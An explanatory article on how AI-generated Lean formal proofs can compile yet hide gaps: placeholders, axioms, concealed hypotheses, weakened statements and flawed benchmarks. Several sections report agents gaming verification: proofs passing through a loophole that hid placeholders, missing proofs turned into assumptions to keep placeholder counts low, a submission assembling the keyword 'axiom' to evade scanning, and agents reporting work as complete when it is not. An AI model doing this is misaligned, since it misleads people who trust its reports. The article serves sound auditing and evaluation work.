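# Shortcuts, weakened statements and false claims of completion in AI-generated formal proofs

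## What does a proof assistant check?

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written as code. Journal proofs leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in, and occasionally an omitted step turns out to be wrong. A proof assistant rejects any step that does not follow from the earlier ones, so its users have to write out the steps a journal proof would omit. Mathematicians call rewriting a proof this way *formalisation*, or *autoformalisation* when a language model does it. Most recent AI work uses the proof assistant Lean 4; others include Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar.

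For decades people formalised mathematics slowly, by hand. Thomas Hales and some twenty collaborators took ten years to formalise a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, as Lee (2026) recalls in *(auto)formalization, but why*. Early results from language models were modest. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Codex, a model trained on computer code, translated 38 of 150 competition problem statements perfectly into Isabelle. By March 2026, thousands of Claude 4.5 Opus agents (language models that run in a loop with tools such as a file editor and the Lean compiler) could produce 130,000 lines of Lean from a 500-page graduate textbook within a week, according to *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026). In August an internal Anthropic model wrote 13 million lines in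 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

Proof assistants are attractive because people mostly don't have to read the code they check, and nobody is going to read 13 million lines. But some AI-generated code compiles, meaning that Lean processes it without an error, even though it assumes steps it should prove, proves a weaker theorem than the published one, or rests on a definition with no content. The agent that wrote the code may still report that the work is done. All of this can happen when Lean is working correctly, because Lean checks less than people tend to assume.

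### How a theorem looks in Lean

Take the school inequality between the geometric and the arithmetic mean of two numbers. The version below follows an example that Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor use in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, a tutorial from November 2026:

```
theorem gm_le_am (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

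The name after the keyword `theorem` is arbitrary. The bracket `(x y : ℝ)` introduces two real numbers. The next two brackets are hypotheses. `hx` names the assumption that x is not negative, and `hy` names the same assumption about y. A colon then separates the hypotheses from the conclusion. All of this is the *statement*. The *proof* goes after `:=`. Here there isn't one yet, and the placeholder `sorry` makes Lean accept the claim without a proof and print a warning.

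To finish the proof, an author replaces `sorry` with an argument. One could square both sides and rearrange, which leaves (x − y)² ≥ 0 to prove. In practice, authors write the argument as *tactics*, short commands that transform the open goal or search for a way to prove it.

The hypotheses matter as much as the conclusion. Without `hx` and `hy`, the theorem is false, because when x = y = −1 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. If `x = y` is added as a hypothesis instead, the theorem remains true but covers only a nearly trivial case.

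### What the kernel does

In most programming languages, a type is a label such as "natural number" or "text", and the compiler reports an error when a program puts text where a number should go. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that the object has the type its author gave it.

Lean first translates the file into a small core language and fills in details the author left implicit. The tactics run and produce a complete proof object in that language. The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of Lean, then works out the object's type by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. If the two match, either as written or after computations the kernel can do itself, the kernel accepts the theorem, and later proofs may use it.

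Proof search can rely on unreliable tools because the kernel checks the result. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide to writing a kernel, explains that a faulty tactic can only produce a faulty proof object, which the kernel rejects. The same holds for human authors and language models. If the kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether an agent found it by guessing or by trying a thousand variants. Users also don't have to rely on a single kernel, because Lean can export its proofs for other programs to check. The Lean kernel arena, a public comparison of such checkers, exported all of Lean's main library, which came to 112 million lines in the export format. The fastest checker in its *Test "mathlib"* checked it in 63 seconds.

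Relying on Lean still requires trusting that the rules of its logic are consistent and that the kernel implements them correctly. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a missing check in the kernel. It was produced with AI assistance and contained no placeholders. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) recounts that three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. The bogus proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. It is somewhat reassuring that getting past both kernels took two separate bugs, but less so because AI systems are getting good at finding such bugs. In The Lean Language Reference's *Validating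 a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers recommend checking unreviewed AI-generated proofs as thoroughly as malicious ones.

### Axioms and the library

An *axiom* in Lean is a claim declared true without proof, and anyone can declare one. Lean cannot tell whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. If it isn't, any statement can then be proved. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's official manual gives an example in which an author declares a contradiction as an axiom and proves 2 = 5 in the next line.

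Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms:

- *Propositional extensionality* makes two statements equal when each implies the other.
- *Quotient soundness* applies when one groups objects by a relation, as one groups the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. Related objects then count as equal.
- *Choice* supplies an element of any collection known to have one.

Working mathematicians routinely use all three. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains that one can also use choice to derive the law of the excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false.

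The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, including those that come in through other theorems it cites. Lean implements `sorry` using an axiom named `sorryAx`, so the list also shows when a theorem relies on a placeholder elsewhere in the project. The command does not list a theorem's hypotheses, because they are part of its statement. The guarantee is therefore always relative, as Lee puts it: the theorem holds given the axioms and assumptions that went into it.

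Authors rarely build directly from the axioms. They import Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, which human experts review. Mathlib has 107,386 definitions, 220,675 theorems and 588 contributors, according to its statistics. If a formal theorem uses only definitions from Mathlib, a reader can rely on the reviewers for what they mean, but someone still has to read any definitions that an agent had to invent.

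### A statement can compile and be wrong

Lean separates a claim from its proof, though in everyday speech "theorem" covers both. The kernel can verify that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Here is Buzzard's formal version, under a shorter name:

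```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

`Prop` is Lean's word for a statement, and `def` names the statement without asserting that it is true. The statement here is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean compiles this definition, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero. When a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, the statement becomes 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³, or 0 ≠ 0, so no proof of it will ever compile.

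Requiring that a, b and c are not zero fixes the statement. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, a plan for a formal proof, includes this condition in its version for n = 3, and Mathlib's *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* likewise rules out only nontrivial solutions. Mathlib also defines the claim for other number systems, where the same formula can be false. It fails for polynomials, as Mathlib's documentation notes, and for the real numbers, since 1³ + 1³ equals the cube of ∛2.

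Buzzard's error is the less dangerous kind. An agent that tries to prove a false statement gets stuck, and sooner or later someone looks at why. An error that makes the statement *easier* doesn't prompt anyone to look. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates both errors with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, a compact set is a closed and bounded one.) A faithful Lean version needs the hypothesis that the set has at least one point. Without it, the theorem is false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. Another version puts the quantifiers in the wrong order, so it requires only that for each point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y. Taking x = y always works. All three versions compile as statements. The kernel will never accept a proof of the version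 without the hypothesis, but it will accept a one-line proof of the version with the quantifiers swapped, even though that proof shows nothing about the original theorem.

The meaning of a formal statement also depends on the definitions it uses. In Lean, division by zero gives zero, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers, which no textbook reader would expect. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found formal problems whose meaning these conventions had changed unnoticed. In research mathematics, the definitions can be very long. Buzzard's Xena post reports that a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central open question in geometry when researchers posed it, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Axiom Math's classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty.

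Some researchers already divide the checking between themselves and the kernel. The AI assistant Claude Code helped write the Lean code for *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a paper on fitting mathematical models to measured data. The human authors compared the formal statements with their original results and left the line-by-line checking to the kernel.

### Two different tasks

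Reports that an AI system "proved it in Lean" can refer to either of two tasks, and they leave room for different failures.

In one kind of task, someone else writes the formal statement and the agent has to supply a proof. Most benchmarks for theorem-proving models work this way. The agent can leave a placeholder, declare a convenient axiom or exploit a flaw in the software that checks the submission. Automatic tools can look for all of these. The agent cannot change the theorem, provided the tools compare the submission with the original. The weak point is then the statement itself, which a person or program may have written incorrectly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five widely used benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. Many of these are duplicates or merely suspicious patterns, but 398 came with a machine-checked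 certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the theorem or hypotheses that no object could satisfy. Such a defect can make a problem trivial or impossible, so a model's score may come out too high or too low. Checking every statement by hand takes a lot of work. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) describes a compromise in which every task is checked automatically and only selected statements, where the translation looked risky, are compared by hand.

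In the other task, the agent gets a paper or a book and writes the definitions, statements and proofs itself, so it also decides what it has to prove. It can add a hypothesis that is not in the source, drop one of several cases, or define the central object so that any claim about it is trivial. It can also leave out the hard theorem and formalise only the easy lemmas around it. All the failures from the fixed-statement task are still possible.

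*AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that a good translation of this kind should have. The kernel should accept it, it should contain no placeholders, its statement should match the source with no added assumptions or missing conditions, and its proof should follow the source's argument. Lean can certify the first two, but a human or another model has to judge the others. *Paper2Lean* (November 2026) reported the formalisation of 20 research papers on mathematical optimisation, and all the formalisations compiled without placeholders. Experts judged 473 of the 494 formal items faithful to the papers, but not the other 21, which had also compiled.

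The number of lines or proved lemmas is therefore a poor measure of progress. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) argues for checking whether the code contains each definition, lemma and theorem in the paper being formalized.

Real projects often mix the two tasks. *Turing Agent* (2026) gives them to separate agents, and the main theorem has to pass a review before work on its proof begins. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a project in which humans wrote only the one-line goal and agents wrote the intermediate statements. If the goal uses only Mathlib's notions, an odd intermediate lemma does not undermine the result, because the kernel has checked every step leading to the goal.

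For a textbook, Gloeckle and colleagues designated 340 theorems and definitions as targets, and someone would have to compare each one with the book. They hope that, with formalisation, people will eventually need to trust only the kernel and a few dozen lines of reviewed definitions and statements per publication. That seems realistic for papers whose subject Mathlib already covers, but it is a long way off for something like the Hodge conjecture, whose statement alone takes 10,000 lines.

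## How can steps be missing from a proof that compiles?

An agent that can't prove a hard lemma can still produce a theorem that depends on it. Lean offers several ways to do this, and people use all of them for honest work, such as planning a long proof before filling in the details. Some ways make the missing step easier for a reader to find than others.

### Four ways around one lemma

Harald Helfgott proved in 2013 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His proof is long and difficult, but the theorem easily implies that every even number greater than 8 is the sum of four primes. Subtracting 3 from such an even number leaves an odd number greater than 5, which is the sum of three primes, and 3 is the fourth. For example, 10 − 3 = 7 = 2 + 2 + 3, so 10 = 2 + 2 + 3 + 3.

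Suppose an agent has to formalise the consequence. It defines `ThreePrimes` as the formal version of Helfgott's statement and `FourPrimes` as the formal version of the consequence. It also fully proves `subtract_three`, which derives `FourPrimes` from `ThreePrimes`. But it has no proof of `ThreePrimes`. Each of these sketches, in a file of its own, compiles anyway:

```
-- A placeholder in the lemma
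theorem three_primes : ThreePrimes := sorry
theorem four_primes : FourPrimes := subtract_three three_primes

-- An axiom
axiom three_primes : ThreePrimes
theorem four_primes : FourPrimes := subtract_three three_primes

-- An extra hypothesis
theorem four_primes (h : ThreePrimes) : FourPrimes := subtract_three h

-- A field of a class
class PrimeSums : Prop where
  three_primes : ThreePrimes
theorem four_primes [PrimeSums] : FourPrimes :=
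  subtract_three PrimeSums.three_primes
```

In the last sketch, `class` declares a kind of object with one *field*, which holds a proof of `ThreePrimes`. The square brackets make Lean search for such an object automatically whenever someone applies the theorem. An ordinary *structure* works the same way, except that the user supplies the object by hand.

Only the placeholder produces a warning, and Lean attaches the warning to the lemma, not to `four_primes`. The command `#print axioms four_primes` gives these results:

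| Where the missing proof went | What the list shows besides standard axioms |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | `sorryAx` |
| Axiom | `three_primes` |
| Extra hypothesis | nothing |
| Field of a class | nothing |

The command doesn't list hypotheses, and in the last two sketches `ThreePrimes` is a hypothesis that anyone applying the theorem must supply. The list is correct in all four cases, but the extra hypothesis changes the theorem. `four_primes` now proves only that Helfgott's result implies the consequence, which is the same theorem as `subtract_three`.

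A reader can spot `(h : ThreePrimes)` in a theorem's statement and ask where the proof is. `[PrimeSums]` is easier to overlook because Lean code is full of harmless square brackets. An author can also put `variable [PrimeSums]` at the top of the file, and Lean then adds the assumption to the theorems below it, even though it doesn't appear in their own lines. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) mentions a similar trick, "inconsistent variables put before the theorem", as a simple way for AI to make a proof look believable.

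Anyone who uses the class version has to construct a `PrimeSums` object, which requires a proof of Helfgott's theorem. But if `four_primes` is the last theorem in the project, nobody uses it, so nobody has to supply that proof.

The axiom list gives only each axiom's name, which the author chose, so a reader has to look up the axiom's statement. An unfamiliar name doesn't always indicate a gap in the argument. According to The Lean Language Reference, names containing `_native` mark calculations that compiled code carried out and the kernel accepted without checking.

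### How a gap spreads

When a proof applies a lemma, Lean uses only the lemma's statement and never looks at its proof. Kyle Miller, a Lean developer, explained this in *does lean use the proof of a lemma when applying it*, where rzeta0 (2024) had expected an error from a proof that applied a lemma whose only proof was `sorry`. Buzzard added that `sorry` is "viral".

One unproved lemma near the bottom of a project affects every theorem that depends on it, possibly hundreds, even if none of them contains the word `sorry`. Someone who looks only at the main theorem may not notice the gap. Lean's editor puts blue double check marks next to a theorem it has accepted, even when a lemma the theorem uses is unfinished.

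An added hypothesis spreads differently. A theorem that applies the hypothesis version of `four_primes` has to supply a proof of `ThreePrimes`. If its author doesn't have one, they usually add the same hypothesis to the new theorem. This repeats until the main theorem has the hypothesis too. A careful reader can find it there, unless a structure now hides it.

Placeholders are useful because gaps spread this way. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system of agents that formalises research papers. Theo first proves a theorem from unproved lemmas, then works on the lemmas. A lemma can look reasonable but be too weak for the theorem that needs it, and finding this out before proving the lemma saves work.

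A successful build does not show that a proof is complete. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark in which models fill placeholders in real Lean projects, therefore requires the file to compile with exactly one placeholder fewer and the goals of all the remaining placeholders to be unchanged. Without the second condition, a model could fill one placeholder by changing what another one is supposed to prove.

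Searching the text for suspicious words isn't reliable either. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on a cloud service for checking Lean code, mentions a submission that assembled the keyword `axiom` from two fragments during compilation, so the whole word never appeared in the source.

### The audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs

Evaluations of theorem-proving models often count a proof as correct if it compiles and its text doesn't contain `sorry`. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (August 2026), Vamshi and Yang reported how much this can inflate a score. They ran three small prover models on four benchmarks, two of competition mathematics and two of physics. They then added `#print axioms` to every proof that compiled, compiled it again, and rejected it if the list of axioms contained `sorryAx`.

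All the rejected proofs came from one model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on one benchmark, PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from an undergraduate competition. The model either wrote whole proofs independently or worked inside a tree search, which plans a proof in steps and makes more attempts at plans that have already led to proofs that compile.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | After the audit | Share rejected |
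|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

One rejected proof was meant to show that a tower of n twos and a tower of n − 1 twos leave the same remainder when divided by n. A tower of three twos, for example, is 2 to the power of 2². The model's proof looks like an ordinary induction. It checks the easy case, n = 2, gives a step from each number to the next, and combines the two. The step is the hard part, and there the proof tries one tactic after another and ends with `apply?`, which searches the library for a theorem that fits. When Vamshi and Yang removed `apply?`, the proof no longer compiled.

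The loophole was already known. When `apply?` fails, Lean fills the goal with a placeholder, and in Lean 4.9.0 the warning about it could go missing. In the discussion Rute started, Niels Voss says that Wang Jingting had noticed bogus proofs of this kind in DeepSeek's own paper in April 2025. Voss recalled that Lean 4.13.0 had fixed the bug by accident, but Vamshi and Yang still found it in version 4.15.0.

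The figure of 19 of 44 comes from one model and is not a general rate of cheating. That model has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2025, and the Lean version was already old by the time of the audit. The other two models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, had no rejected proofs on any benchmark. The tree search does not seem to be the cause, because with 128 attempts the share of rejected proofs was about the same without it.

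But the audit changes which model looks better. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model appeared to solve 44 problems to Goedel-Prover's 36. After the audit, the score was 25 to 36 in Goedel-Prover's favor. Any benchmark that counts compiled proofs can have the same kind of error, and adding one line to each file would have prevented this one.

Larger models of that generation had related problems. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on graduate-level algebra in which the informal argument was right but the formal proof failed. Nineteen had faults such as leftover placeholders, endless repetition and unmatched brackets. The evaluation rejected all of these attempts, so they didn't raise the model's score.

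### When placeholders turn into assumptions

An agent that formalises a paper writes its own statements, so it can remove a placeholder by adding the unproved claim as a hypothesis. A model working on PutnamBench can't do this if it respects the benchmark's fixed statements.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents, under human supervision, formalised a theorem in quantum complexity theory in 63 days. The researchers at first counted a task as finished when its theorem compiled. On 29 April 2026, the project had only one explicit `sorry`, in the main theorem, but 114 of the 283 definitions and theorems in its plan were still not fully formalised.

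Agents replaced constructions with assumptions. For example, one lemma was meant to construct a quantum measurement with certain properties, but an early version assumed that such a measurement existed. The lemma compiled, but any theorem that used it then had to construct the measurement.

The number of placeholders stayed at one for 335 commits (saved changes to the code), then rose to ten when the agents restored the intended statements. They filled the last placeholder on 23 May. The finished library has 126,367 lines and no placeholders, and it uses only standard axioms. One of the mathematicians behind the original theorem audited its main statements.

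*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a project in which the number of placeholders rose as the formalisation improved. The review process was designed to allow for this, so it counts a faithful statement with an open `sorry` as progress and undoes a change that proves an unfaithful one. An agent that works only to reduce the number of placeholders has the opposite incentive.

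Lu and colleagues also added a scanner for hypotheses that repeat a theorem's conclusion. It wouldn't catch `four_primes`, because the hypothesis there differs from the conclusion, even though all the difficulty lies in proving that hypothesis.

### When is an assumption legitimate?

A ban on assumptions would make ordinary mathematics impossible. Every theorem has hypotheses, and structures that contain them are common in Lean. One of Theo's formalisations concerns *fractional covers*, which assign weights to sets. The Lean structure contains a weight function and three facts about it: no weight is negative, none exceeds 1, and the weights add up to enough to cover each required set. These facts define a fractional cover, so a theorem about fractional covers may assume them. Jana and colleagues tell their agents to assume a property through a class or structure if that's how the library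 does it.

`PrimeSums` looks similar in code, but its field is a theorem that somebody has to prove, not part of a definition. To tell the two cases apart, a reader has to know what the source defines and what it claims to prove.

Results from earlier papers are a harder case. Mathematicians cite them without repeating the proofs, and referees rarely recheck them. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues argue that a formalisation should follow this practice by proving what the paper proves and declaring the results it cites as axioms, each with a label and a citation. In Theo, an agent can mark a lemma as a published result, and a model judge then compares the axiom with the cited theorem. This is meant to be the only way to add an extra axiom.

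They tried this on the main theorems of seven papers, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. Two formalisations use only the standard axioms, because the agents also proved the earlier results they needed. The other five each add one to three axioms. For instance, the formalisation of an OpenAI manuscript on covering graphs with cycles assumes three classical theorems of graph theory.

Later work can remove such axioms, which *Beyond the Library* calls *paper chaining*. In the example above, if someone formalises Helfgott's proof, a theorem with the same statement could replace the axiom `three_primes`. The axiom would then no longer appear in the list for `four_primes` or anything built on it. Before making the replacement, human reviewers have to check that the axiom and the theorem make the same claim.

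One of the extra axioms breaks Theo's rule because it is not an earlier result. It is an inequality, Lemma 2.9 in Huy Tuan Pham's 2025 paper on fractional covers, and the paper's proof of it uses another lemma. Theo's agents found that this other lemma is false as stated, and a computer check confirmed a counterexample with 13 elements. The paper's proof of the inequality therefore fails, though Pham's theorems may well be true. The agents had no other proof, so they declared the inequality as an axiom and derived the two main theorems from it. Anyone who prints the axiom list will see the inequality there, but it would not have appeared if the agents had put it into a structure instead.

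Soltani Moakhar and colleagues treat the number of axioms as a measure of how self-contained a paper is. The measure is rough because a single axiom can replace most of a proof, as Pham's does. Rute accepts that an axiom may stand for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but he thinks that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". He is writing about claimed solutions to open problems, which warrant suspicion, but his worry also applies to axioms that state published theorems, because each is somebody's translation of the theorem. If the translation omits a condition, the axiom may be false even though the theorem is true.

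### Disclosed conditions and concealed gaps

Number theorists have long published theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody regards these proofs as faulty, because the assumption is part of the claim. The hypothesis version of `four_primes` is just as legitimate if its author presents it as "Helfgott's theorem implies that every even number above 8 is the sum of four primes". It is then a *disclosed conditional theorem*. If the author presents the same code as a proof that every even number above 8 is the sum of four primes, it contains a *concealed gap*. The kernel can't distinguish the two, because they differ only in how people or agents describe the code. An agent may create a concealed gap without bad intentions, by adding a hypothesis to get past an obstacle and leaving it out of its final summary.

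*Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) is an example of how to disclose assumptions that `#print axioms` does not list. A table in the paper summarizes the command's output for 175 formal results and lists only standard axioms. According to the caption, the model's premises are in the theorems' hypotheses or come from cited empirical work. Without the caption, readers could easily conclude from the table that the results assume nothing else.

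Even a careful project can need this kind of explanation. *Beyond the Library* correctly lists a paper by Gravin and Jia, on where to place a facility that serves many people, as needing no extra axioms. But two of the paper's theorems add copies of a predicted location to the data, and the number of copies is a constant c times the number of people n, rounded down. The stated bounds can fail when cn isn't a whole number, so the formal theorems assume that it is. The axiom list cannot show this assumption. Readers can find it only in the formal statements or in the appendix, where Soltani Moakhar and colleagues explain it.

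*A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) reports separately whether the code builds, which axioms each main theorem uses, whether placeholders remain anywhere in the project, and how the formal statements compare with the informal ones. The paper keeps these checks separate because they "answer different questions". In the version of `four_primes` that takes Helfgott's theorem as a hypothesis, only comparing the formal and informal statements would reveal the missing proof.

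## How does a formal theorem come out weaker than the published one?

An agent that assumes a hard lemma, as in the hypothesis version of `four_primes`, proves a weaker theorem than the published one. Even without assuming a lemma, it might prove a result only for small matrices when the published theorem covers every size, or prove only one direction of an equivalence. The code then has no placeholders or extra axioms, and every proof in it is correct.

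### Two questions about two statements

Comparing a Lean statement with the published one means checking whether it implies the published one and whether the published one implies it. The table shows the possible answers for the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means, √(xy) ≤ (x + y)/2 for all nonnegative real numbers x and y.

| Lean statement | Implies the published one? | Follows from the published one? | Result |
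|---|---|---|---|
| 2√(xy) ≤ x + y for all nonnegative x and y | yes | yes | equivalent |
| The inequality, and the two sides are equal only when x = y | yes | no | stronger |
| The inequality, assuming x = y | no | yes | weaker |
| The inequality and the claim about equality, assuming y = 4x | no | no | neither |

The first question matters more, because if the answer is no, the published theorem does not follow from the one in the Lean code. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups the last two rows as *divergent* statements. A stronger theorem is usually welcome, because the published one follows from it.

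An added hypothesis may sound like extra rigour, but it makes a theorem weaker, because the theorem then applies to fewer cases. In Lean, the weaker theorem follows from the original in one line:

```
theorem gm_le_am_of_eq (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) (h : x = y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 :=
  gm_le_am x y hx hy
```

The proof of the weaker theorem applies the original one and never uses `h`. Deriving the original from the weaker theorem would require proving that x = y, which is false for most pairs of numbers.

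A single mistake can make one half of a theorem weaker and the other half stronger. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on GPT-5.2 to formalize a theorem from complex analysis. The theorem states that an analytic function g has a logarithm exactly when two conditions hold: g is never zero, and g maps every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent wrote the second condition so that it is always true, which means the formal version claims that g has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero. The claim that g is never zero if it has a logarithm is true but weaker than the original. The converse is stronger than the original and false, because g(z) = z is never zero on the plane without the origin but has no logarithm there.

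The false statement compiled because the agent only had to translate the theorem and could leave the proof as `sorry`. An agent that also has to write the proof cannot prove a false statement but can still prove a weakened one, so the errors that survive in finished projects are probably mostly weakened statements.

### When both theorems are true

The two questions have a technical problem, because in logic a proved statement follows from any other statement, even an unrelated one. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) gives the example of the statements that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational. Mathlib proves both, so Lean accepts a proof that each implies the other. Such a proof assumes that 5 is prime, never uses that assumption, and proves that √2 is irrational using the library. By that standard, no proved theorem could be weaker than another proved theorem. A useful test has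 to check that the proof of one statement uses the other.

Earlier tests tried to ensure this by limiting how Lean may search for the proof. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced BEq+, a test that tries a fixed set of strategies to prove each statement from the other. The paper already mentions that library theorems can make unrelated true statements look equivalent.

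Li and colleagues instead allow only certain steps for deriving one statement from the other. A step can rearrange a statement logically, rewrite it with an equation or equivalence from the library, change its variables, or weaken it. Weakening includes dropping one of several conclusions, adding a hypothesis, and replacing a specific object with the claim that some such object exists. Two statements count as equivalent if permitted steps lead from each to the other.

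In an October 2026 comparison on 100 non-equivalent pairs of formal statements, chosen to be hard, BEq+ wrongly accepted 54 and the researchers' own search program accepted none. On an ordinary benchmark, the two programs performed much more similarly, and each missed more than a third of the equivalent pairs. Better provers make the unrestricted test worse. With two of the four prompts tried, a language model proved both directions for about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs.

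Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, use the two-way test to see in which direction agents go wrong. For each of 178 problems at postgraduate or research level, they prepared a set of smaller statements, often one for each conclusion of the theorem, that together are equivalent to it. Lean then checks whether the agent's theorem implies each of these statements, and whether they jointly imply the agent's theorem. In August 2026, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and a set of Lean tools called Numina-Lean-Agent produced 110 formalisations that compiled:

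| Result of the checks | Formalisations |
|---|---|
| Both directions pass | 20 |
| Only the weaker direction passes | 20 |
| Only the stronger direction passes | 5 |
| Neither passes | 65 |

In the 25 cases where exactly one direction passed, the agent's theorem was too weak four times as often as it was too strong. This fits the expectation that weakenings survive, though the sample is small. The 65 cases are harder to interpret because an implication may hold even if Lean failed to prove it.

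All of these tests need a trusted formal version of the theorem. If the trusted version contains a mistake, an agent that makes the same mistake passes. A book that nobody has formalised has no trusted version, so a person or a model has to compare the Lean code with ordinary English.

### An agent formalises a textbook

Meek and colleagues used agents to formalize John Butcher's *Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, a book about computing approximate solutions to equations that describe how a quantity changes. Mathlib contains almost none of this subject, so the agents had to build most of the theory themselves.

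Their system works in cycles. A Planner reads the state of the project and writes instructions. A Worker then states a theorem in Lean with `sorry` as its proof, checks that it compiles, and fills in the placeholders one at a time. An Evaluator reads the changes, the Worker's report and the record of recent attempts, and scores the progress from −2 to 2. After four consecutive scores of zero or less, a Consultant gives advice. The Planner and the Worker ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the Evaluator on a Claude Sonnet model. None of them remembers earlier cycles, so they communicate through files in the project. After 388 cycles and at least 215 hours of active work, the project had 59,340 lines of Lean.

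Some rules apply regardless of the Evaluator's verdict. The Worker can't save changes unless the edited files compile, and the number of placeholders can't rise without a stated reason. None of these rules involves comparing a theorem with the book. Lu and colleagues had seen agents turn missing proofs into assumptions while the placeholder count stayed low, and the placeholder rule could encourage the same thing here. Meek and colleagues did not test whether it did.

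The agents fully proved 84 of the book's 175 statements, or 48%. They stated 12 more in Lean but left at least one placeholder in each, although a table in the paper lists zero placeholders for the project. The agents at least stated more than 74% of the material in four of the five chapters, but only 35% in the long chapter on Runge–Kutta methods, a family of step-by-step methods.

### What "almost the theorem" looks like

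Theorem 550A in Butcher's book is about a certain kind of n × n matrix, for every n. The agents proved seven separate theorems, one for each n from 1 to 7. All seven are correct, but they don't cover n = 8 or above, and no finite number of such cases would prove the full theorem. An agent might settle for this because, with a small fixed n, it can often write out every entry of a matrix and finish by calculation, while the general theorem needs an argument that works for all sizes at once.

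Some special cases are harder to notice. In ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, one of the reference formal statements covered only complex scalars, although the source also allowed real ones. Experts later corrected it. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) notes that a small restriction like this does more damage in a large project, where later theorems build on the restricted one.

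Sometimes the restriction is an extra hypothesis. The book states Theorem 514A without any condition on the size of a certain matrix, but the Lean version assumes a bound on it, in a hypothesis the agent named `h_norm_obligation`. In proof assistants, an obligation is something still to be proved, so the name is a fairly accurate label for a gap. Theorem 520B gained two hypotheses, an invertibility condition and a requirement that the method's intermediate values satisfy certain equations. Definitions 530B and 530C also gained conditions that aren't in the book.

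In the cases that Meek and colleagues checked by hand, the most common problem was that the Lean code covered only part of a statement. Definition 312A uses four equations to define elementary weights, internal weights and derivative weights, but the agents defined only the derivative weights. Definition 356B explains when a method is reducible and how to construct the reduced method, but the Lean version includes only the condition for reducibility.

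A claim that exactly one object exists also has two parts, existence and uniqueness. People often think of the existence part as the theorem, but uniqueness matters a great deal in numerical analysis. The equation y′ = 2√y with y(0) = 0 has the solutions y = 0 and, for t ≥ 0, y = t². A theorem that only guarantees some solution doesn't determine which of the two a computer should approximate. The instructions for Meek and colleagues' model judges give existence without uniqueness as an example of a divergent statement.

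Proving only one direction of an equivalence can be just as misleading. The powers of a matrix shrink to zero exactly when all its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. People use this theorem by calculating the eigenvalues and concluding that the powers shrink to zero. A Lean theorem that assumes the powers shrink to zero and derives the bound on the eigenvalues is true but useless for that purpose.

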